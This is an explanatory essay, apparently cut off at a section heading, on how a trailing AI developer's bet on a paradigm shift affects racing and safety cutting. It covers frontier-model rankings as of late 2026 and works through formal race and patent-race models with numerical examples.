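# How trailing AI developers' bets on a paradigm shift change the AI race

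## Background: leaders, trailing developers and paradigm jumps

An AI race is a competition among developers to build the most capable AI system. The leader is the developer with the most capable technology at a given moment. A trailing developer (economists prefer "laggard" or "follower") is one behind the leader, and the gap is the difference in capability between the two. Much of the concern about such races is that a developer trying to be first can save time by skipping work that would have kept its system from doing harm.

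A trailing developer usually has to repeat progress that the leader has already made. But it may believe that the next technical approach will reset the race, so that even a year's lead would count for little. This belief could make the developer more reckless, because it gives the developer hope of winning, and without that hope it would have no reason to hurry. It could also make the developer more patient. A developer that expects the current race to matter less has less reason to cut corners to win it, and might do better to save its money for the next one. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how soon the developer expects the change and partly on how the leader responds.

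### What a paradigm jump does to the leader's assets

A paradigm jump is a change of technical approach that makes much of the leader's accumulated advantage worthless, however large or small the scientific advance. A fairly modest new method can close the gap between the leader and trailing developers if it makes the leader's chips and data unnecessary. But if a new method runs on those chips, uses that data and fits into the leader's products, the gap may stay the same or even widen, even when the method is a major scientific advance.

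A leading AI developer's most visible asset is computing power, or compute, which is distributed very unevenly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A new approach that needs as much compute as the old one, on the same sort of chip, would leave that imbalance in place. Only an approach that needs far less compute, or a different kind of hardware, would make the leader's data centers less valuable.

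A leader's data is more vulnerable to a paradigm shift. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes one candidate for the next approach, the world model, which learns how objects and spaces behave, whereas a language model learns from text. Several well-known scientists have moved to this work, including Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company. If world models came to matter more than chatbots, a leader's collection of books and web pages would lose much of its value, and recordings of the physical world would become more valuable. The leader's loss would not be total, because some of the advances behind chatbots also apply to building a robot's brain, according to Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University.

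A leader's staff and code partly carry over to a new paradigm. Researchers can learn a new approach in months, but software tuned for one kind of training may have to be discarded. Customers tend to stay through a change of method, since most of them buy a result and do not care what produces it, so the leader still has an income while it switches.

The last asset, safety research, differs from the others. A developer builds tests, monitoring tools and training methods that suit its current systems. If a jump makes these useless, the leader loses an advantage but no rival gains one, because nobody yet knows how to check the new systems.

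A jump can therefore end in two ways. In one, it destroys so much of the value of the leader's assets that a trailing developer can pass the leader instead of closing the gap step by step, which economists call leapfrogging. In the other, the leader loses its old technical advantage but copies the new approach, or buys the company that found it, and its money, compute and customers soon put it back in front. The outcome depends mostly on how long the newcomer can keep the approach to itself compared with how long the leader needs to switch. A trailing developer that bets on a jump is betting both that the new approach will work and that the leader will be slow to adopt it.

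### Three decisions that the belief may change

A trailing developer must first decide whether to stay in the race. A lead can be so large that rivals give up because they cannot expect to get ahead, an effect known as preemption. Hope of a paradigm jump weakens this effect. Suppose that staying in costs $3 billion and first place is worth $50 billion. A developer with a 2% chance of winning by ordinary means has an expected prize of $1 billion, so it should quit. Now suppose it comes to believe that there is a 20% chance of a jump, which would give it a 50% chance of beating the leader. Its estimated chance of winning rises to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%, which is worth $5.8 billion, so it stays even though the technology has not changed. But if the leader would absorb the jump and keep a 90% chance of winning, the trailing developer's chance falls to 3.6%, which is worth $1.8 billion,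 and it should quit.

A trailing developer that stays in the race can follow the leader's approach, which works and will probably narrow the gap without closing it, or bet on a new approach that will probably fail. The choice depends on how much second place is worth. An ice hockey team that is a goal down in the last minute replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. If nearly all the reward in AI goes to the winner, a trailing developer has a similar reason to gamble, and the leader does not. But a strong second place in AI can bring in a lot of revenue, and a developer that depends on that revenue could lose it by gambling.

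It is hard to predict whether betting on a paradigm jump will lead a trailing developer to spend more or less on safety. Haste helps most when the race is close, since a few weeks can then decide who wins. If the developer expects the jump soon and expects to come out of it level with the leader, it may start to cut safety work in order to be first with the new approach. If it expects the jump only in some years, gaining a few weeks today helps very little, so cutting safety to gain them makes little sense. But a developer that must impress investors every quarter to survive until the jump may hurry now, whatever it believes about the long run.

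These decisions also affect one another. If a trailing developer stays in the race when it would otherwise have quit, it has some effect on everyone's safety even if it is careful itself, because the leader can no longer count on having time to spare.

### Research risk and safety cutting

People say a developer in this position "takes more risks", but the phrase refers to two largely unrelated things.

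Research risk is the chance that a line of research fails. For example, a developer might spend $2 billion and eighteen months on a new kind of neural network that performs no better than the systems already on sale. Its investors would lose their money and some of its staff would lose their jobs, while the public would only miss out on a possible new product.

Safety cutting means spending less time or money on preventing harm in order to move faster. Imagine a second developer whose research has succeeded and produced a model that works well. A rival is about to launch, so the developer shortens its testing from eight weeks to two, and the testers miss that the model will help a novice break into a hospital's computers. The shortcut mostly harms outsiders. In the worst case, it causes a shared disaster, a harmful outcome that hits every competitor, whoever causes it.

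Research risk and cuts to safety can easily move in opposite directions. The first developer has taken on a great deal of research risk, but it has nothing to release for eighteen months and no launch date to beat, so it has little reason to cut safety. The second may be cutting safety even though it follows the best-proven approach in the industry and takes hardly any research risk. The two can also rise together, most simply when a costly new project takes over the computers or people that the safety team was using.

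A paradigm jump can also increase danger even when the developer doesn't cut corners on safety. If the new approach makes the old tests useless, a developer that spends as much as ever on safety may still release a more dangerous system than before.

### Who leads and who trails in December 2026

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a common measure of AI capability, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number. Epoch AI set the scale so that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. A ten-point difference should represent the same advance anywhere on the scale.

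Anthropic and OpenAI lead, followed by Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174 on the index, as Bogaart and colleagues reported. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists these two models at the top of the index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), eight points below the current record.

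Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of eight points amounts to roughly seven months. When Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones in the first part of 2026, the average gap was also eight points, but the average delay was only four months. At least part of the difference arises because the best score rises in steps. A big release immediately widens the gap in points, but it doesn't change how long ago the leader passed the trailing developer's current level.

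For Google, even four months is probably too long, because it has released two stronger models since Argon. A second index, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis on a different scale, includes both. Argon scored 50 on it on October 27, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version. Three weeks later, Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 and ranked third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

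Other developers are further back. In the October ranking, no model from Meta or Elon Musk's xAI ranked above Argon. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46 points against the leader's 58. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the lag may grow to as much as nine months. These figures may understate how far behind the trailing developers are. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to tests with private questions or answers, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from three points to 12. Artificial Analysis counts Kimi as open-weight,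 although its weights were still unreleased.

First place changes hands quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index on October 27. Google took the lead the next day, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and by November 17 Anthropic was back in front with Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no later model has led for much more than three months. A developer that is a year behind, or about 14 points, is therefore well outside the leading group. Google, a few months behind at most, can hope to catch up by ordinary means and has less need of a paradigm jump.

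### The leader's response and the idea of equilibrium

The leader can also work on the new approach as insurance, push harder on the old one to earn what it can before a jump arrives, or decide that the trailing developer is too far behind to matter and use the spare time for safety work. Its best choice depends on what it expects the trailing developer to do, and vice versa.

Game theory deals with this circularity by looking for an equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each developer, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for all of them, as when two developers both neglect safety because each would fall behind if it alone took more care.

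A trailing developer's hope for a paradigm jump can change the equilibrium of the race even if the jump never comes. If that hope keeps the developer in the race and the leader knows this, the leader may hurry more than it would against a rival that was about to quit. How much it hurries depends on the size of the gap, the value of winning and the harm that a disaster would do to each side, which are the quantities used in formal models of AI races.

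## Standard two-player race models and the developer that is behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Two teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and a team can gain ground by taking fewer precautions. Several later models keep this trade-off between safety and speed but change the assumptions about how far a small lead settles the race, whether developers can wait, and whether the loser's carelessness also matters.

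### A race that shortcuts can win

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c + (1 − s), so giving up some safety raises the score by the same amount. The team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a shared disaster with probability 1 − s. The loser never finishes its system, so its safety level does no direct harm.

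A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead in capability by a gap of D. The gap has the same units as safety, so a trailing team that is 0.4 behind must be 0.4 less safe than the leader to draw level. If the leader's safety level is s, the trailing team can win only by setting its own just below s − D. It then wins for certain, and its AI works safely with a probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D. If it accepts defeat instead, it receives 1 − e whenever the leader's AI is safe, which is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

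s − D > (1 − e)s, or s > D/e.

The leader therefore sets its safety level at D/e. A higher level would tempt the trailing team to overtake it, and the leader has no reason to choose a lower one. The risk of disaster is then 1 − D/e, which falls to zero once the gap is as large as e, because the leader can then choose complete safety.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, for example, the leader's safety level is 0.5. The trailing team's is only 0.1, which makes its score equal to the leader's. The trailing team still loses, so its shortcuts never cause a disaster, but they stop the leader from taking more care. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

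Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Each capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and a large μ means that capability matters much more than shortcuts. Both teams face the same problem, so they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the higher chance of winning adds εes/μ to the team's expected payoff. The extra danger subtracts ε/2, because it counts only in the half of cases in which that team wins. The teams settle where the gain and loss are equal, at s = μ/(2e), which makes the risk of disaster 1 − μ/(2e). At μ = 2e, the teams take no shortcuts and the risk is zero.

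If e and μ are both 0.8, the risk is 50%. If the same two teams knew both capabilities, the gap between them would average μ/3 and the average risk would be 1 − μ/(3e), or 67%. This race is safer when the teams don't know either capability, because they can't find out that they are nearly level, which is when they would cut safety the most.

### How much a small lead settles

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the developer with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, instead made the chance of winning rise smoothly with the lead. A developer whose score is higher by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a developer wins 62% of the time at m = 5 and 99% of the time at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the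 model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, and the case of two developers who know they are equally capable shows why. If a developer cuts safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. This adds es × mε/4 to its expected payoff, while the extra risk of disaster again subtracts ε/2. The two effects balance at a safety level of 2/(me). With an enmity of 0.8, the risk of disaster is 75% at m = 10 and 50% at m = 5. At m = 2.5 or below, cutting safety raises the chance of winning too little for either developer to do it.

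Luck also lets the trailing developer win sometimes, so some of the risk of disaster comes from its system. When the higher score always wins, all of the risk comes from the leader's system. With an enmity of 0.8, a decisiveness of 5 and a gap of 0.5, the leader's equilibrium safety level is about 0.76 and the trailing developer's is about 0.44. The trailing developer wins only 30% of the time, but it is so much less careful that it accounts for half of the 33% total risk.

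Developers who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case they cut safety sharply. Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is high and capability matters a lot, making every team's capability public is more dangerous than letting each team know only its own. Emery and colleagues showed that this depends on how decisive the race is, which they measure with a parameter m. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, making capabilities public raised the risk only when m was above 6, the level at which a margin of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races it lowered the risk. The published version of the paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), also concludes that public information is less risky than private information except when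 decisiveness is high.

The loser's system may also do harm, so Emery and colleagues made total safety a weighted average of the winner's safety level and the loser's. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight increases, because losers are more often the less capable developers, who cut more on safety, and because every developer has less reason to be careful when part of the benefit depends on someone else's care. This version probably describes AI companies better than a race in which only the winner's system affects safety, since several of them have powerful systems on the market at once.

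### Deploying now or waiting to learn more

A developer in these models chooses its safety level once. In practice, it can also hold a system back until it understands the system better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) built a game around that choice. They had rival states and military technology in mind, but the rules could also apply to companies.

Each player has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the start of each period, both players see both levels and simultaneously choose whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology. A player can deploy any version up to its own level, so a player at level 2 can deploy either the most powerful version it knows how to build or a basic, level-1 version that it understands better. At the end of each period, a player below level 3 moves up one level with a fixed probability that is the same for both players.

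A more powerful version is more likely to win. But a version at the limit of a player's knowledge is more likely to cause a disaster than one a level below that limit. An attempt may also do neither, in which case the race goes on. If both players deploy, the one with the more powerful version goes first, and the other gets a chance only if the first attempt neither wins nor causes a disaster. When the versions are equally powerful, each player is equally likely to go first. A player that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win with no risk of failure or disaster.

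The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e is enmity and again lies between 0 and 1. A disaster gives both players −1. If neither player ever wins and no disaster occurs, each receives −q, which is better than losing but worse than winning.

The important comparison is between a gap, where the leader is at level 2 and the trailing player is at level 1, and a tie at level 2. In a gap, the only version the trailing player can deploy is at the limit of its knowledge. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version at much lower risk.

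The table shows an example of the game with invented numbers. Deploying at the limit of one's knowledge causes a disaster 20% of the time, and deploying one level below that limit causes one 2% of the time. A level-2 version ends the race, by victory or disaster, 70% of the time. New knowledge comes so slowly that the players ignore it.

| Position | Enmity | Chance that a basic version ends the race | Trailing player | Leader | Risk of disaster |
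|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.6 | 50% | Deploys | Deploys its most powerful version | 31% |
| Gap | 0.3 | 50% | Waits | Deploys a basic version | 4% |
| Gap | 0.6 | 25% | Waits | Deploys a basic version | 8% |
| Tie at level 2 | 0.6 | 50% | Deploys a basic version | Deploys a basic version | 4% |

In the top row, a trailing player that waits will almost certainly lose the race, a loss of about 0.6. Deploying has a 50% chance of ending the race at once, so it avoids about half of that loss, or 0.3. It also carries a 20% chance of a disaster with a loss of 1, which is an expected loss of 0.2. Since 0.3 is more than 0.2, the player deploys. The leader would otherwise have used its safer version, but its rival is about to take a 20% risk of a disaster that would harm them both. The leader therefore uses its most powerful version to try to deploy first, even though that version is just as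 dangerous.

If the enmity is halved, the trailing player can save only half as much, about 0.16, and it no longer gambles. It also stops gambling if the enmity stays at 0.6 but its basic version is only half as likely to end the race. Stafford and colleagues call the player in the top row a frustrated laggard, meaning one that is too far behind to win by being patient but could still win by being reckless. They compare it to a runner who is behind near the end of a race and could win only by cutting a corner. A runner much further back gives up, because cheating wouldn't help.

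Their proposition formalizes this using p, the chance that a basic version ends the race, and r, the risk of disaster when a player deploys one level below its knowledge.

- If ep is at most 2r, nobody deploys before mastering the technology, and there is no risk in a gap or a tie.
- If ep lies between 2r and a higher threshold, τ, the trailing player waits, and a tie is more dangerous than a gap.
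- If ep is above τ, the trailing player gambles, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie.

The lower threshold, 2r, comes from the choice that tied players face. If both wait, each loses the race half the time, which gives an expected loss of e/2. Deploying the safer version reduces a player's expected loss by a share p, or pe/2, but adds a risk r of disaster, so it is worthwhile only if ep is greater than 2r. The higher threshold has no simple formula. The proposition requires r to be low, the risk at the limit of one's knowledge to be intermediate, and knowledge to grow either slowly enough or quickly enough. Where the game has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues took the least dangerous one, so real players could end up in a more dangerous one.

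They also found that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, a trailing player holds back if the most powerful versions would cause a disaster more than about 17% of the time. Once research brings the risk below that threshold, the only equilibrium is for both players to deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage, and the total risk jumps. A partial safety advance can thus lead a trailing developer to race when it would otherwise have held back.

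In both this game and the earlier one by Armstrong and colleagues, a trailing developer with no hope of winning does no harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, a closer race is always more dangerous, but in this one the danger may peak while the trailing developer is still clearly behind, because catching up gives it a safer way to compete.

### Racing, pacing and hidden progress

All of these races end when someone wins. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies two firms that earn profits throughout and can speed up or slow down at any time. The paper appeared in September, the same month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to pace the frontier, meaning to slow capability work until safety work can keep up.

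Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g that is lower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may happen at any moment, and the risk does not fall as the firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

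Under racing, both firms always move at top speed. Under pacing, tied firms that have reached the threshold move along it at speed g and run no risk. If one firm is ahead, it slows down or pauses until the other catches up, as long as the threshold is not too far behind, and then they continue together.

Whether these patterns are equilibria depends on the effective hazard, a rate that summarizes how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of each firm's profits. If the hazard is lower than this, both firms prefer to race and pacing cannot last. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. If the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α, a leader would slow down even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria,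 and the firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in this middle range. A leader that is slightly ahead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival would then join it in pacing, slowing down is worthwhile. If the rival would race on regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at once, so the leader races.

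A trailing firm always moves at top speed, even under pacing, because only the more capable firm's position affects the danger. Until it catches up, the trailing firm can raise its profits without adding any risk. It also has to keep the leader willing to wait, and the leader loses more by waiting when the trailing firm moves slowly.

Racing in this model means only moving fast. The firms do not choose how careful to be, and a capability level that is safe for one is safe for the other. A real trailing developer may speed up by skipping tests. Catching up would then be dangerous in itself, as it is when Emery and colleagues assume that the loser's system can also do harm. The paper's reassuring picture of a trailing firm therefore holds only if the firm can catch up without sacrificing safety.

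Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's new capabilities only after a delay, L, because developers use models internally before releasing them. A firm that secretly stops pacing can run at top speed for the whole delay and build a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival has the same top speed, so it cannot win back that lead by racing. A longer delay allows a larger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

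When the danger is greater, pacing can be sustained despite a longer delay before rivals learn of new capabilities. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, pacing holds for delays of up to 0.61 units of time if the hazard is 0.9, but only up to 0.09 if it is 0.6. If the hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can be sustained at any delay, although racing also remains an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, which would shorten the delay.

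A trailing firm may not join a slowdown even after it has caught up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled three equally advanced labs and found that when one slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly. Risk falls much less than it would if the same rule bound all three.

### When the size of the disaster drops out

Most people would expect developers to be more careful if a disaster would be worse. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this intuition can fail completely. Two players are ready to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual work that people can. It costs I to deploy and is worth V to whoever does so first. It works as intended with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each player X. If the second player gets no share of the prize,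 the payoffs are:

- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)X − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)X

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. The player deploys whenever πV is greater than I, however large X is.

Suppose that deploying a technology costs 10, and that the technology has an 80% chance of working, which is worth 50, and a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs 1,000. A player expects to lose 170 by deploying first and 200 by letting its rival deploy, so it deploys first. Tan calls the range of technology values in which players deploy at an expected loss the suicide region. A worse disaster enlarges this region because it raises the value needed for an expected gain but doesn't change the value at which players start to deploy.

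The algebra is correct, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rival will deploy anyway, so a player cannot choose an outcome in which nobody deploys, which would be worth 0 rather than a loss of 170. Tan defends this assumption on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default. He accepts that a leader would go back to weighing harms against benefits in the ordinary way if it could verify that its rival could not deploy for a long time. A leader that is far ahead is often in that position, and the size of the disaster then matters again to its decision.

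*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), shows how much depends on the rival's response. In its model, two firms decide when to stop developing permanently, and stopping removes the future danger. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, and both know that they are rational, they never develop beyond a definite limit. But if each strongly suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The players in Tan's model behave as if they had this suspicion.

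The other assumption is that both players' systems are equally safe. Suppose a trailing developer has to rush, so its system works only 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the leader's. With the same cost and prize as before and a loss of 100 from a disaster, the trailing developer expects to lose 5 by deploying and 20 by letting the leader go first, so it deploys. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000, it expects to lose 275 by deploying and 200 by holding back, so the larger disaster deters it. Tan warns that a trailing player may rush out an unsafe system when it sees that the leader is about to deploy, but in exactly that case the disaster terms no longer cancel. They also don't cancel when a developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's. It then becomes more eager to deploy as the disaster gets worse, which Tan calls the saviour's trap.

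In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the size of the disaster affects the outcome through enmity, the ratio of the loss from coming second to the loss from a disaster, both relative to winning. Suppose winning is worth 10 and losing 2. If a disaster is worth −10, enmity is 8/20, or 0.4. If it is worth −30, enmity falls to 8/40, or 0.2. With a gap of 0.1, the worse disaster lowers the risk from 75% to 50%, because each team has more to lose from its own shortcuts.

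Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, looked at how the two sides respond as the disaster gets worse. Each of two states either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which brings a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. Take a winner-takes-all contest in which the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice. By racing while the leader pauses, the trailing state raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The paper's formulas then give three outcomes:

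- If a disaster costs less than about 1.4 times what winning is worth, both states race.
- If it costs between 1.4 and 3.6 times as much, the leader pauses and the trailing state races.
- If it costs more than that, both pause.

Both sides here hold back more when the potential disaster is worse, but the trailing state is the last to stop racing. It had little chance of winning safely, so it gives up little by racing.

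Developers can also race at an expected loss without this kind of cancellation. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that firms do so when the market exceeds a critical size, but expect to gain from reaching AGI when the market is smaller.

### How the trailing developer catches up

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the gap in capability exists before the race begins and never changes. A trailing developer can make up for it only by being less careful than the leader. Roussel and colleagues and Emery and colleagues add luck, which may let a trailing developer finish first, but the leader's advantage keeps its value. In the suicide region, the players are equally ready to deploy, so neither is behind.

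The other two models let capability grow during the race. In Stafford and colleagues' model, players move up one level at a time and are equally likely to advance. A trailing player must therefore pass through every level the leader has passed through, and it can overtake only if it advances while the leader happens to stand still. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms have the same top speed, so the gap closes only if the leader slows down.

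All of these models treat progress as movement along a single line. The leader is further along it, and its progress never becomes worthless. Decisiveness comes closest to allowing for a change of approach. Emery and colleagues suggest that a race is less decisive when researchers do not know which algorithms will lead to advanced AI, and more decisive when success comes from adding computing power to known methods. If so, uncertainty about the next approach should make a race safer, because shortcuts help less. But in the models this uncertainty affects both developers equally and neither can choose it, so a trailing developer cannot look for a new approach while the leader stays on the old one.

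These models also leave out the cost of staying in the race. A trailing developer that "gives up" stops cutting corners on safety, but it doesn't save the billions that another year of research would cost. It also can't choose between a reliable line of research and a risky one. The models deal almost entirely with cutting corners on safety and leave out most of the risk in research. Economists who study patent races have modeled both the follower's decision whether to keep paying for research and its choice of which line of research to fund.

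## Leapfrogging models: when the follower stays in and which path it takes

In a patent race, firms spend money on research until one of them makes a discovery and takes all or most of the reward. Economists began to model such races around 1980, some three decades before *Racing to the Precipice*. None of their models includes a disaster that would harm every competitor, so followers in them take only research risks.

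### Why a small lead can end a race

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a firm may give up simply because its rival started slightly earlier. In their simplest model, two equally efficient firms pay the same amount for each month of research. A firm's chance of making the discovery each month rises with the number of months it has already worked. The prize is large enough for one firm to profit if it stays in the race alone until the end, but two firms that both stayed until the end would lose money.

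Suppose firm A starts in January and firm B in March. Early research loses money because the chance of success is still too low to justify the cost, so a firm pays for it only to build experience. At some point a firm has enough experience to expect a profit from then on, even against a rival that never quits. A reaches that point before B. A is then certain to stay, and B would lose money by racing it to the end, so B will have to quit. Because B can foresee this, it has no reason to pay for experience it will never use, and it drops out at once.

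Economists call this ε-preemption, after the usual symbol for a very small amount, because any lead, however small, is enough to make the follower quit. B might well have won, since the discovery depends on luck and a firm two months behind would be almost as likely to make it as A. B gives up because it has no chance of becoming the favorite while both firms gain experience at the same speed. Fudenberg and colleagues use "leapfrogging" to mean becoming the favorite, as distinct from winning by luck. In a race that can support only one firm, a chance of a lucky win is therefore not enough to keep a trailing developer in. It needs a way to get in front, such as a paradigm jump.

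### A race with two stages

The follower's prospects improve if research includes a stage where it can get ahead by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues split the race into a discovery stage, in which each firm looks for a basic idea, and a development stage, in which it turns the idea into a product. The first firm to finish a product wins the prize, and all firms learn immediately when one makes the discovery.

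Suppose the prize is 100. A firm in the development stage pays 5 a year and succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, so it needs five years on average. A firm in the discovery stage pays 4 a year and succeeds at a rate of 0.1. Both discount future money at 5% a year.

A firm that is alone in the development stage expects 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15 a year for as long as the stage lasts. The firm's value is this amount divided by the sum of the discount rate and the rate at which the stage ends, or 15/(0.05 + 0.2) = 60. If both firms are in the development stage, the stage ends at twice the rate, so each firm is worth 15/(0.05 + 0.4) = 33.3.

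Now suppose A has made the basic discovery and B has not. If B stays, it pays 4 a year for a 10% yearly chance of reaching a position worth 33.3. That chance is worth only 3.33 a year, so B quits and A's position is worth 60. Before either firm has made the discovery, each has a 10% yearly chance of reaching that position. That chance is worth 6 a year, more than the cost of 4, so both race.

| Position | Value to the firm |
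|---|---|
| Alone in the development stage | 60 |
| In the development stage with a rival | 33.3 |
| In the discovery stage with a rival | 8 |
| In the discovery stage while the rival is in development | −1.9 if it stays, 0 if it quits |

In this example, the firms are level until the first discovery because their chances of success don't depend on experience. When experience does matter in the discovery stage, a head start may still drive the follower out immediately. With other costs and success rates, the follower either races until a certain date and then quits, or stays in unless the leader makes the basic discovery early enough.

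After B has quit, a paradigm jump can bring it back by making A's basic discovery worthless. Both firms are then in the discovery stage again, where racing is worth 8 to each. If restarting its research costs B less than 8, B returns and A's value falls from 60 to 8. If restarting costs more, B stays out and A's value falls to 13.3. B would also stay out if A could carry its discovery over and go straight to developing the new approach.

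In the example, B can close its laboratory, wait for a jump at no cost and then come back. It has reason to stay in the old race in the hope of a jump only if quitting would make it hard to return, for instance because its researchers would leave. In Fudenberg and colleagues' simplest model, a firm that stops can never return. Under that rule, B would have to weigh the chance of a jump against a loss of about 0.67 a year, which is its costs of 4 minus the 3.33 that its chance of catching up is worth.

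### Progress that the leader cannot see

Secrecy can also let a follower get ahead. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, research involves no luck, and a firm wins by completing a fixed number of steps. In each period, a firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It sees its rival's choice only afterwards.

In one example, the prize is 100, and taking one step in a period costs 5 while taking two costs 15. The leader needs one more step to finish and the follower needs two. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has taken more steps in total wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. The follower can tie by taking two steps, but only if the leader takes one. If the leader were sure to take one, the follower would take two, and the leader would then do better by also taking two. If the leader were sure to take two, the follower would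 quit, and the leader could then save money by taking one.

In equilibrium, the leader and the follower therefore both choose at random. The leader takes two steps 70% of the time. The follower quits 80% of the time and takes two steps otherwise. A follower that is two or more steps behind cannot catch up before the leader notices, so it quits and the leader slows to the cheaper pace. The shorter the delay in seeing a rival's progress, the smaller the gap at which a follower still competes. If the delay is short enough, any lead ends the race.

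Hidden progress makes the leader in this leapfrogging model hurry when it could otherwise have relaxed, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, hidden progress tempts a firm to cheat on a slowdown.

Followers are also less likely to give up when knowledge keeps its value without further spending. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), a firm's chance of success depends on both its current research and what it has already learned. A firm that does no research spends nothing and may still succeed, so it never has to quit. Firms tend to rely on their knowledge and spend less as it grows, so the follower, which has less knowledge, eventually does more research than the leader.

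Doraszelski's example is the race to sequence the human genome. The Human Genome Project had planned to finish in 2005. When the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998, the project moved its target to 2003 and sped up sharply, but Celera completed a draft in 2000. The project could not drive Celera out, so the challenge made the whole race faster.

### Why the follower leaves the leader's path

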